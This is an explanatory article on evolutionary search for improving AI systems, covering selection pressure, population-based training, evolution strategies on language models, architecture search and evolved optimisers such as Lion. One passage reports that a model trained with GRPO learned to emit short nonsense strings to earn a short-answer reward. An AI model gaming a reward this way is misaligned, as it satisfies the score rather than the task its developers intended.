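# Evolutionary search for better AI systems, and why the speed-up it brings is hard to bound

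## What evolutionary search is and which parts of an AI system it can change

Evolutionary search improves a design by trial and selection. A computer makes many variants, tests and scores each one, keeps the better ones and builds the next variants from them. John Holland introduced one of its best-known forms, the genetic algorithm, in the 1970s. In AI research, the design is some part of an AI system, anything from the numbers inside it to the code that trains it. Language models now write many of the variants, so AI systems help improve AI systems. This raises the question of how fast such improvements could accumulate, and whether anyone can set an upper limit on the rate.

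In machine learning, a model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The most common kind of model, the neural network, passes the input through layers of simple arithmetic that use those weights. Training sets the weights, usually by running the model on batches of examples and adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Before training starts, someone has to choose settings called hyperparameters, which include the size of the adjustments, the number of examples in each batch and the length of training. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what operation each performs and which layers feed into which.

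A language model needs code in addition to its weights to do a job such as repairing a faulty program. This code, called the harness, assembles the model's instructions, runs the tools it calls and stores its notes. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) argue in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that the harness substantially affects results even when the model stays the same.

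### The loop

The textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a search that starts with 100 random sets of weights for one network. The search runs the network with each set and records how well it performs the task. It keeps the best 20 sets and replaces the other 80 with new ones made from those 20, partly by crossover (taking each weight at random from one of two or more parents) and partly by changing a few weights at random. It then scores the new sets and repeats the process until one is good enough.

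Each set of weights here is a candidate, and the 100 together are the population. The evaluator is the procedure that scores the candidates, and a candidate's score is its fitness. Selection is the rule that decides which candidates become parents and which drop out. Mutation, in the broad sense, is any change that turns a parent into a new candidate, including crossover. Inheritance means that a child keeps most of what its parent had, so a change that helped in round five is still there in round fifty unless a later mutation undoes it.

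The candidates in this loop can also be computer programs, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, and a fixed piece of code runs each new version and returns a score. Mutations used to be random perturbations, whereas a language model, as *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes it, reads the parent program, reasons about how it works and proposes a targeted edit.

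The search space is everything the allowed mutations could ever produce, so a search that changes only weights will never produce a new architecture, however long it runs.

### What each method takes from an evaluation

Most training uses gradient descent rather than evolutionary search. Gradient descent calculates the direction and rate at which the error would change if each weight moved slightly. One pass over a batch of examples gives this information for every weight, of which there can be billions, and the training step then adjusts all the weights together. This requires the error to change smoothly enough with the weights to be differentiated. There is no derivative for swapping one type of layer for another or rewriting a line of code. Evolutionary search can still test such changes because it uses only the score, although each test provides far less information.

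Random search also needs only scores, but it draws every candidate independently and uses the scores only at the end, to pick the winner. Bayesian optimisation, a common tool for tuning hyperparameters, uses the scores to choose what to test next. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far, predicts the scores of untried settings with a margin of error, and tests settings where the prediction is high or the margin is wide. This suits problems with few settings, where each test takes a lot of time or compute.

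Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it does, tries to work out which actions earned the reward, and makes those actions more likely. Risi and colleagues point out that identifying those actions is hard when rewards are rare or arrive long after the action that caused them. In such cases, a method that scores only the whole attempt loses little by ignoring the individual steps. The two kinds of method overlap, though, because some evolution strategies, which sample variants around a central point, use the scores of the whole batch, including the bad ones, to estimate a gradient.

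### Selection pressure

Tournament selection uses one number, S, to set how strongly it favours the best candidates over the rest. It draws S candidates at random from the population, compares their scores, and makes the best of them a parent. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them changes nothing. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) calls tournament selection the standard choice in the field.

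If a tournament draws S contenders from a population of 100, putting each back after drawing it, each draw misses the best candidate with probability 0.99, so all S draws miss it with probability 0.99 to the power S. With one contender, selection has no effect because that contender wins automatically. The best candidate wins any tournament it is in, so its chance of winning is about 2% with two contenders (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02) and about 22% with 25 (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22).

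The effect of tournament size compounds over rounds. Suppose that copies of tournament winners replace the whole population every round, with no mutation. Luck aside, if each tournament has S contenders, the share of the population that does not descend from the original best candidate after k rounds is 0.99 raised to the power Sᵏ. Copies of the best fill more than 99% of the population after two rounds with 25 contenders per tournament, but only after nine rounds with two. Researchers call this number of rounds the takeover time, and *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) uses it as an inverse measure of selection pressure.

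High selection pressure can work well. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, tried five combinations of population and tournament size, and a population of 100 with a tournament size of 25 worked best. But they replaced one candidate at a time and discarded the oldest, instead of the usual worst of a random sample, so no single high scorer could keep producing children for the whole run.

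*Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection* (Legg, Hutter and Kumar, 2004) uses a toy problem that clearly shows how too much selection pressure can hurt a search. Candidates are points in a square crossed by two thin strips, one vertical and one horizontal. A point in the vertical strip scores 1, a point in the horizontal strip scores 2, a point outside both scores 3, and a point in the tiny patch where the strips cross scores 4. A mutation resets one coordinate at random. Almost every candidate starts with a score of 3, and no single mutation leads from 3 to 4, so a candidate must first move into a strip, where it scores lower. A rule that favours high scores tends to pass over the candidates in the strips, even though they are one mutation away from the patch. Legg and colleagues compared tournaments with a rule that picks a score level at random and then takes a candidate near that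 level, so that rare low scorers still become parents. As the strips narrowed, that rule performed much better than either tournaments or random search. However, they designed this artificial problem to be deceptive. On problems where better candidates reliably lead to even better ones, the same rule wastes effort on poor parents.

This failure is called premature convergence. The population fills with near-copies of an early success, crossover between them produces nothing new, and the search stalls on a solution that is better than its neighbours but may not be the best overall.

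### Archives and islands

One remedy is to store past candidates in an archive and draw parents from there as well. Risi and colleagues recount an experiment with a robot and seven lights. Stepping on a lit light turns on one or two others, and the robot must reach a target light that turns on only after a specific sequence. The score depends on how quickly the robot gets there, so early candidates all score nothing and selection cannot favor any of them. The experimenters instead recorded the patterns of lights each candidate produced and rewarded patterns that were not yet in the archive. Candidates that turned on more lights accumulated, and eventually some reached the target.

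Rewarding novelty alone can also fill an archive with candidates that are unusual but useless. Quality-diversity search rewards both novelty and performance. In its best-known version, MAP-Elites, the designer picks a few features of a candidate and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of features, and a new candidate replaces it only if it scores higher. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine ranking programs, uses two features: the length of the code and how much its text differs from the rest of the population. A long, unusual program thus competes only with other long, unusual programs. The number of cells grows quickly as features are added. With ten bins per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. The features also have to be relevant to the goal. Risi and colleagues describe maze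 experiments in which badly chosen features could make the search perform worse than plain optimisation.

Another remedy is to split the population into islands, groups that evolve separately, with a few of the best candidates occasionally migrating between them. A lucky early success can then take over its own island without immediately taking over the others. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands, a migration interval of 50 and a migration rate of 10%.

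Developers who have switched these mechanisms off report that they matter. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that evolves ways of deriving new variables from a dataset. Merging its islands into one pool hurt performance more than any other change tested. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two versions of the MAP-Elites grid with a simple rule that admits any newcomer better than the current worst, and beat the earlier results used for comparison only with a grid. The developers tested their own tools on a few tasks, so the results are better evidence that diversity helps than of how much it helps.

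Mutation by a language model can erode variety, as selection does. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate small programs in chains of 300 mutations, accepting every valid result so that there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Classical random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, which may exaggerate the effect.

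### What can evolve, and what a test costs

Evolutionary search usually runs two loops at once. The inner loop trains or runs one candidate, and the outer loop changes candidates according to their scores. In a search over architectures, the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent on the weights and the outer loop is evolution, so the two methods are more often combined than used as alternatives. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) separates the two loops in its software. One function supplies the code for a language model to improve, and another runs the model's idea and returns its measured value. Evolution, reinforcement learning or plain repeated sampling can then serve as the outer loop without changing the inner one.

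The amount of compute the inner loop needs largely determines how many candidates the outer loop can test. The ranges below are rough because they depend heavily on model size.

| What changes | What one evaluation involves | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the network on its task, often several times to average out luck | Seconds to minutes for small networks, with no training |
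| Training settings (hyperparameters) | Training a model with those settings, fully or part of the way | Minutes for a small model, weeks for the largest |
| Architecture | Building and training the network, usually in a reduced size | About 3.8 GPU-hours in the search by Real and colleagues |
| Learning algorithm | Training one or more models with the new rule | Several training runs, so researchers keep the models tiny |
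| Training code | Applying the edit, running the training, measuring time or accuracy | One training run, often wasted if the edit breaks the code |
| Harness | Running the agent on a set of tasks with the weights fixed | Minutes to hours, mostly language-model fees |

Real and colleagues trained 20,000 candidate architectures on 450 GPUs (the processors on which most training runs) in about seven days. That is roughly 75,600 GPU-hours, or about 3.8 per candidate. They limited the computation by searching over small networks with short training and enlarging only the winners, one of which became the image classifier AmoebaNet. This assumes that what works in a small network also works in a large one. Population-based training saves computation differently, by changing the settings during training. Searches over training code can test candidates in batches. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated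 AI Research* (2026) sampled 80 ideas per round, each of which had to run before it could be scored.

When mutations are better, a search needs fewer of them and can use more computation to test each one. Georgiev and colleagues compare FunSearch, an early system for evolving programs with a language model, with its successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch used millions of samples written by its model, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its tests can run for hours on many specialised chips.

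### Speed-up and acceleration

AlphaEvolve has also changed how its own language models are trained. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, a routine used heavily in training Gemini models. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up roughly a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

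A speed-up is a one-time factor by which some piece of work becomes faster or cheaper, whereas an acceleration is a rate of progress that itself keeps rising. If a laboratory needs twelve months for each generation of models and a discovery doubles its pace once, every later generation takes six months. The pace is higher but constant, so this is a speed-up. If instead each generation doubles the pace at which the laboratory builds the next, the intervals shrink from twelve months to six, three, and one and a half, and progress accelerates for as long as the doubling lasts.

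Early on, it is hard to tell a laboratory whose speed-ups are shrinking from one whose speed-ups never fade. If the first generation doubles the pace, the next raises it by a half, the next by a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the intervals between generations keep getting shorter but level off at about two and a half months.

People who expect the gains to continue usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at producing its own next improvement. The Gemini result, a 1% cut in training time, partly fits this description because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. But shorter training doesn't necessarily produce a model that proposes better mutations. The effect is also small, since ten successive 1% cuts would shorten training by a little under 10%. To tell whether such gains grow, hold steady or shrink, researchers would need to measure several passes around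 the loop in the same way, and the Gemini result covers only one.

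## Population-based training and the evolution of model weights

The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights. One value rarely suits a whole run, because large updates tend to help early on and small ones later, so engineers plan a schedule of values. Choosing one of ten values at each of twenty points gives 10²⁰ possible schedules. Bayesian optimisation would need many full runs one after another. Random search can do its runs in parallel, but it uses as much compute on weak schedules as on strong ones.

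Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed training a few dozen models in parallel and having the weaker ones copy the stronger ones partway through. The method learns from results during training, yet takes no longer than one training run.

### The algorithm

Each member of the population, called a worker, trains its own model with its own settings. Most of the time it repeats *step*, an ordinary gradient-descent update of the weights. *Eval* measures the model on the score the researchers care about, which can be one that gradient descent cannot use. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last change for a fair comparison. The translation experiments required 2,000 steps between changes.

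A worker that is ready runs *exploit*, which compares its score with other workers' scores. Under one rule that Jaderberg and colleagues tried, a worker in the bottom 20% replaces its weights and settings with those of a random worker in the top 20%. *Explore* then changes the copied settings, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2. The worker returns to *step* and continues training from the copied weights. Workers do not have to wait for each other.

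A candidate here is a partly trained model together with its settings. Mutation changes only the settings, and gradient descent does the rest.

A worker that copies another's weights keeps all the training that went into them, so it can test new settings without starting again. At the end, the researchers can trace the winning model back through these copies to see which settings were used at each stage. It may have trained with one learning rate up to the first copy, a slightly lower one up to the second, and so on. The search finds this schedule in the time of one training run, but uses one run's worth of compute for each worker.

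### A worked example

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a model with only two weights, θ₀ and θ₁. The true goal is to maximise Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which peaks at 1.2 when both weights are zero. Two workers, A and B, start at (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42. Worker A's settings let it reduce only θ₀, and worker B's let it reduce only θ₁. If they train separately, A ends at (0, 0.9) and B at (0.9, 0). Each then has Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, and further training does not help.

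Now suppose the weaker worker copies the other's weights every four steps but keeps its own direction. (In the original, it also changes its direction slightly.) Suppose also that each step shrinks a weight by a tenth, and that B copies if the workers tie.

| Steps | Worker A | Worker B | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.59, 0.90), Q = 0.04 | (0.90, 0.59), Q = 0.04 | B copies A |
| 8 | (0.39, 0.90), Q = 0.24 | (0.59, 0.59), Q = 0.50 | A copies B |
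| 12 | (0.39, 0.59), Q = 0.70 | (0.59, 0.39), Q = 0.70 | B copies A |

After eight steps, B has already passed 0.39 because it built on A's progress with θ₀. The two workers continue towards 1.2, which neither could approach alone. In the original experiment, most of the improvement came from copying, and changing the direction added a little.

### Results in games, translation and image generation

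The 2017 experiments on games compared population-based training with random search using the same number of workers. The experiments on translation and image generation compared it with carefully hand-tuned schedules.

| Task | Workers | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment | 40 | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
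| 6 StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score (clarity and variety) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gain in translation was small, perhaps because people had already put a lot of work into the learning-rate schedule. The search found a similar schedule by itself, in which the learning rate started low, jumped a thousandfold and then decayed.

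Population-based training did worse with small populations. With ten workers, it fell behind random search on two of the four Atari games, but with 20 it was ahead on all four. On one maze level, copying both weights and settings scored 96, compared with 74 for copying only the weights. Copying only the settings scored about the same as random search, which got 82. In the two populations whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues drew, every final model descended from a single initial one, as happens under strong selection.

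DeepMind later used the method to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team game played in a first-person 3D arena, and published the results in *Science* in 2019. Thirty agents learned by playing with and against each other. A win comes only at the end of a match, so each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and population-based training evolved the sizes of those rewards along with the learning rate. The agents eventually won more often than strong human players. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system from the same year, used its population, called the league, mainly to supply opponents. The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents, so newer ones had to keep beating old strategies, and it included "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. In both systems the test became harder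 as the population improved, because the opponents came from the population.

### Greediness and a remedy

Population-based training compares models by their current scores, which favours quick gains. Lowering the learning rate usually raises the score at once, but doing so too early leads to a worse final model. A worker that lowers its rate too early therefore scores well at first, and others copy it before the harm shows in its score.

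In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) measured this on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. The usual hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for 30 passes through the data before cutting it to a tenth. Ordinary population-based training began lowering the rate almost immediately and reached 71.7% accuracy, against 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

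Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the workers into sub-populations that form a chain. The last sub-population selects on the current score, as before. Each earlier one selects for weights that improve quickly when trained with the next one's settings. Separate workers, called evaluators, measure this by taking weights from one sub-population and settings from the next, training for a while and recording how fast the score rises. If an evaluator's model is improving clearly faster than the best model in the next sub-population did from a similar score, the worker training that best model copies the evaluator's weights. A model with a high learning rate can therefore survive despite a low current score if it improves quickly once the rate drops.

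FIRE PBT assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. This assumption held well enough on ImageNet for FIRE PBT to reach 76.5% accuracy. But each experiment used 50 workers and about 50 times the compute of one training run to match a schedule that people already had. The search would be more useful for a new kind of model that nobody has tuned. FIRE PBT also learned faster than ordinary PBT on two simulated robot-walking tasks, where good schedules are less well known.

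### Evolution strategies

Population-based training leaves the weights to gradient descent. Evolution strategies change the weights directly, using only scores. Each round makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, scores them all and updates the original:

θ ← θ + (α / Nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the current set of weights, and εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. Copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the amount of noise, and Fᵢ is its score. The sum runs over all N copies, and α is the learning rate.

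Suppose one copy of the model adds noise ε to its weights and scores 5, while another subtracts ε and scores 3. Together they contribute 5ε − 3ε = 2ε, so the original weights move towards the better copy, but no copy becomes a parent itself. With enough copies, the average approximates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the score. The blurring lets the method handle scores that jump and have no gradient of their own.

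Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that evolution strategies could run in parallel on many machines. Machines that train one model together normally have to exchange gradients, each as large as the model. With evolution strategies, every machine has the others' random seeds and can recreate their noise, so each needs to send only its score, a single number. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, one hour of evolution strategies used about as much compute as a published one-day run of A3C, a reinforcement-learning method, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much game experience but saved computation by not calculating gradients.

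### Applying them to language models

Language models have billions of weights, and in the worst case the number of updates the method needs grows in proportion to the number of weights. But Salimans and colleagues had pointed out that the number of updates depends on the difficulty of the problem. For example, feeding every input to a model twice doubles the number of weights without making the task harder.

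In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies of the model per update. They compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. On Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5%.

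In a second test, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to produce brief strings of nonsense symbols unless the penalty for straying from the original model was strong enough. Evolution strategies did not do this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour regions of weights where many nearby models score well, and that models using this kind of trick rarely lie in such regions.

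The advantage of evolution strategies on Countdown has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Abdi's group and Qiu's group tested some of the same models on Countdown, including a 1-billion-weight Llama model. Evolution strategies gave that model similar scores in both studies, 16.8% and 15.2%, but GRPO gave it at best 14.5% in Qiu's study and 37.6% in Abdi's. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to reflect a weak GRPO baseline. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer 4-billion-weight model and found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on four tasks after 300 updates. The two methods look roughly equal in accuracy on models of this size, and which one does better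 depends on the model and the tuning.

Evolution strategies may have a clearer use when the score depends on several outputs together. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model on how well its answer to a question fits its separate reply about whether it knows the answer. Standard gradient-based training is awkward to apply to this relationship.

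### Forgetting and random drift

Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the models lost existing abilities. After about 200 updates, a model trained with evolution strategies had nearly stopped improving at Countdown, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, kept falling, to about 10% below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

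Hoy and colleagues attribute this to a random walk. Most small changes to the weights don't affect performance on the task. The scores carry no information about those directions, so every update adds a small random step along them, and the steps accumulate. The theory predicts that the squared distance from the starting weights grows as α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights and T the number of updates.

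With the paper's settings of α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 updates and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After all four tasks, or 400 updates, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. GRPO had moved the weights only 1.84. Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore drift unrelated to the tasks.

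### Cheaper copies

The formula also implies that a hundred times as many copies would reduce the drift tenfold, if the learning rate stayed the same. Large populations used to be impractical because each copy needed its own set of noise as large as the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two short random lists. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but the two lists together hold only 8,192 numbers. For billion-weight models with large populations, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

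In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 7% to 33%. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with more than a million copies per update. It predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized model of a different design trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per update, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

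In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) examined the drawbacks of using the short lists to generate noise. They constructed a case in which this simplified noise pushes the weights away from the best solution. But they calculated that for matrices 4,096 wide, it makes the update only 0.098% noisier than full noise would. In their tests on language models, more complex noise brought no reliable gain.

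They made a larger saving with LOO-ROLL, a version of EGGROLL that tests each set of noise once and compares the score with the average of the other copies. EGGROLL tests each set twice, once added and once subtracted. On a 14-billion-weight model, LOO-ROLL completed about 523 updates in the time EGGROLL took for 200, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. When both methods had the same number of tests, the difference almost disappeared, so the gain came from fitting more updates into the same time. This speed-up can happen only once, because every set of noise needs at least one test.

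### Merging models

Hoy and colleagues also mixed the weights of their GRPO and evolution-strategies models in different proportions, and the mixtures performed about as well as the originals. Evolutionary model merging relies on models that can be combined like this. It starts with several fine-tuned versions of one base model and evolves the recipe for combining them, for example how much of each model to use in each layer. For two models with 32 layers, evolution then has to search over only 32 numbers instead of billions, and testing a recipe requires no training.

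Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used this approach in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025). They combined a Japanese language model with mathematics models trained mainly in English, and the merged model could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The search was cheap because others had already paid to train the models it combined.

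## Evolving network architectures and learning algorithms

Evolution strategies and model merging don't change the network's design. To evolve the design itself, researchers need a description that a program can change at random and still get a network that runs. Real and colleagues used the one from an earlier system called NASNet, which represents an image classifier as two small wiring diagrams.

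### The NASNet cell

A NASNet network is a stack of modules called cells. Normal cells keep the image the same size, and reduction cells shrink it. All cells of the same type share a design, so the search has only two cells to design, however deep the network is. People set the depth and width by hand.

Each cell starts with two inputs, the outputs of the two cells before it, and makes five combinations. Each combination takes two of the results available so far, applies an operation to each and adds the outputs. For example, the first combination might average each 3-by-3 patch of input 0, take the largest value in each 3-by-3 patch of input 1, and add the two to make result 2. The second combination can use 0, 1 and 2. After five combinations, the cell joins any results it has not yet used and passes them on.

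A cell has five combinations with two inputs each, and each input needs a source and an operation, which makes 20 choices per cell. Most of the eight possible operations are convolutions (small filters that slide across the image). These choices allow about 3 × 10²⁹ descriptions of a pair of cells, although many describe the same network.

A mutation usually makes one small change to this list, either connecting an input to a different source without creating a loop or swapping one operation for another. In the other 5% of cases, the child is an exact copy. Every child is a valid network, but mutations can't add a ninth operation or change how the cells are stacked.

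### Aging evolution

The search then runs as follows.

1. Build 100 random architectures, train each one briefly and measure its accuracy on images kept out of training.
2. Choose a parent by a tournament of 25 candidates.
3. Copy the parent's architecture, mutate it and train the child from scratch.
4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest candidate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 20,000 models have been through training, then return the most accurate model from the whole history.

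Removing the oldest candidate, even if it is the best, keeps one lucky score from dominating the search. Training starts from random weights, so the same architecture scores differently each time. Suppose an architecture usually reaches 93% but happens to reach 94% once. If the search removed only poor candidates, this one could stay for the whole run and keep winning tournaments. With aging, the search removes it after adding 100 more children. Its design then survives only if its descendants also score well when they are trained, and they start losing if they fall back to 93%.

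Real and colleagues tested this explanation on a toy problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores, and aging did better there too. It also did better in most of their small-scale comparisons on images.

### The AmoebaNet experiment

The week-long search on 450 GPUs used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each candidate was a small network trained on one GPU for 25 passes through the data. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best 20 architectures from each run and trained them for 600 passes. They named the most accurate one AmoebaNet-A and retrained it on ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes.

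| Model | Origin | Weights (millions) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (first guess correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | People | 79.5 | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | Another automated search | 86.1 | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 86.7 | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Evolution | 469 | 83.9% |

The 83.9% was a record at the time. At similar sizes, AmoebaNet-A was 1.3 points ahead of the best hand-designed network in the comparison and level with the other automated designs. Making the network more than five times larger added the last 1.1 points.

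Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same training code and 20,000 models per run. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a second neural network built each architecture one choice at a time and was rewarded for the architecture's accuracy. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took, but the two methods ended up about equally accurate. The evolved networks needed less computation to run. Both methods beat random search, although later comparisons often found only a small margin over random search when experts had already filled the search space with good designs.

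### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google used evolutionary search to modify the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layers let each word draw on information from other words. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the search space combined attention with convolutions, and the winning design, the Evolved Transformer, used both along two paths. The Google team reported that it matched the translation quality of the original large Transformer with about 38% fewer weights.

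The search was expensive because every candidate had to train from scratch. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of running it on 200 of Google's TPU chips at up to $150,000. The same paper describes a search by gradient descent that cost about $1,250 and produced slightly better results in three of four runs.

So's group then searched for a language model that takes less compute to train and found *Primer* (2021). Two changes to the Transformer account for most of its gains. One squares the output of the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 gives 0. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention layers to mix information from neighbouring positions in the text. The group reported that Primer cut the compute needed to train a 500-million-weight model to a quarter. At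 1.9 billion weights, it matched the Transformer with a third of the compute.

### Learning algorithms written as programs

These searches all started with human-designed parts and trained the networks by gradient descent. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve the whole learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations.

Each candidate is a program with three functions. *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* turns an input into an answer, and *Learn* changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. All three start empty. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, changes one of an instruction's arguments, or replaces a whole function with random instructions. People typically learn the 65 available operations, such as adding vectors or taking a sine, by the end of high school. The operations don't include derivatives or ready-made machine-learning functions.

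Good programs are very rare in this space. Even on the simple task of fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard hand-written method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its lead grew on harder tasks. To make these tests feasible, Real and colleagues had to limit the programs' operations and fix their length.

In one experiment with a limited set of operations, evolved programs had to reproduce the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. When there was only one such network, the search produced a program with that network's weights written into it. With 100 different networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned the weights for each task. It did this with a version of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a layered network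 affects the error.

The main experiment removed those limits and ran 10,000 parallel searches that exchanged programs. The task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart using compressed images. The best program reached 84.1% on full-size images, against 82.2% for a two-layer neural network that Real and colleagues had tuned with the same total compute. That program used three techniques that people already used in some form: adding noise to its inputs, scaling its gradients to a fixed length and combining the weights from all stages of training.

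The search also adapted to its conditions. A learning rate that fell over time evolved in all 30 runs when training had to be short, but in only 3 of 30 when training was longer. However, the programs processed one example at a time and had no loops, so the search had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The programs also could not express convolutions, which good image classifiers of the time relied on.

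### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the search to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They started from AdamW, the usual choice, instead of an empty program. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

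Evolution changed this program using 45 mathematical functions, a population of 1,000 and tournaments of two. About 89% of the new programs were equivalent to earlier ones, so the search could reuse their scores. The whole effort took about 3,000 TPU-days. Random search and tuning AdamW's constants each did worse, even with four times the compute.

The winning program still contained unnecessary steps. Chen and colleagues removed them by hand to get Lion, which keeps one running average, m, for each weight. Leaving out weight decay (a gentle pull towards zero), its rule for a new gradient g is:

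change = −(learning rate) × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function keeps only the direction of each weight's update, so if m starts at zero, a weight with a gradient of 3 and one with a gradient of 0.001 move by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average instead of two. In one image-classification set-up, it needed 8 TPU chips instead of 16.

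### From small tests to large models

Chen and colleagues tested candidate optimisers on a small task that each had to finish within 20 minutes on one chip, but the training runs they wanted to improve could be more than 10,000 times larger. They therefore checked the best candidates on a task about 500 times larger than the small one. At some point in a search, the score on the small task kept rising while the score on the larger one fell, because the optimisers were adapting to features of small training runs. This happened early in half of 50 searches, and the searches in which it happened later tended to produce better optimisers.

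To address this, the researchers tested programs on increasingly large tasks. Only programs that beat AdamW on a task ten times the size of the original moved on to one a hundred times the size. This method uses most of the computation on a few promising programs, but it misses ideas that work only at large scale because the first test eliminates them.

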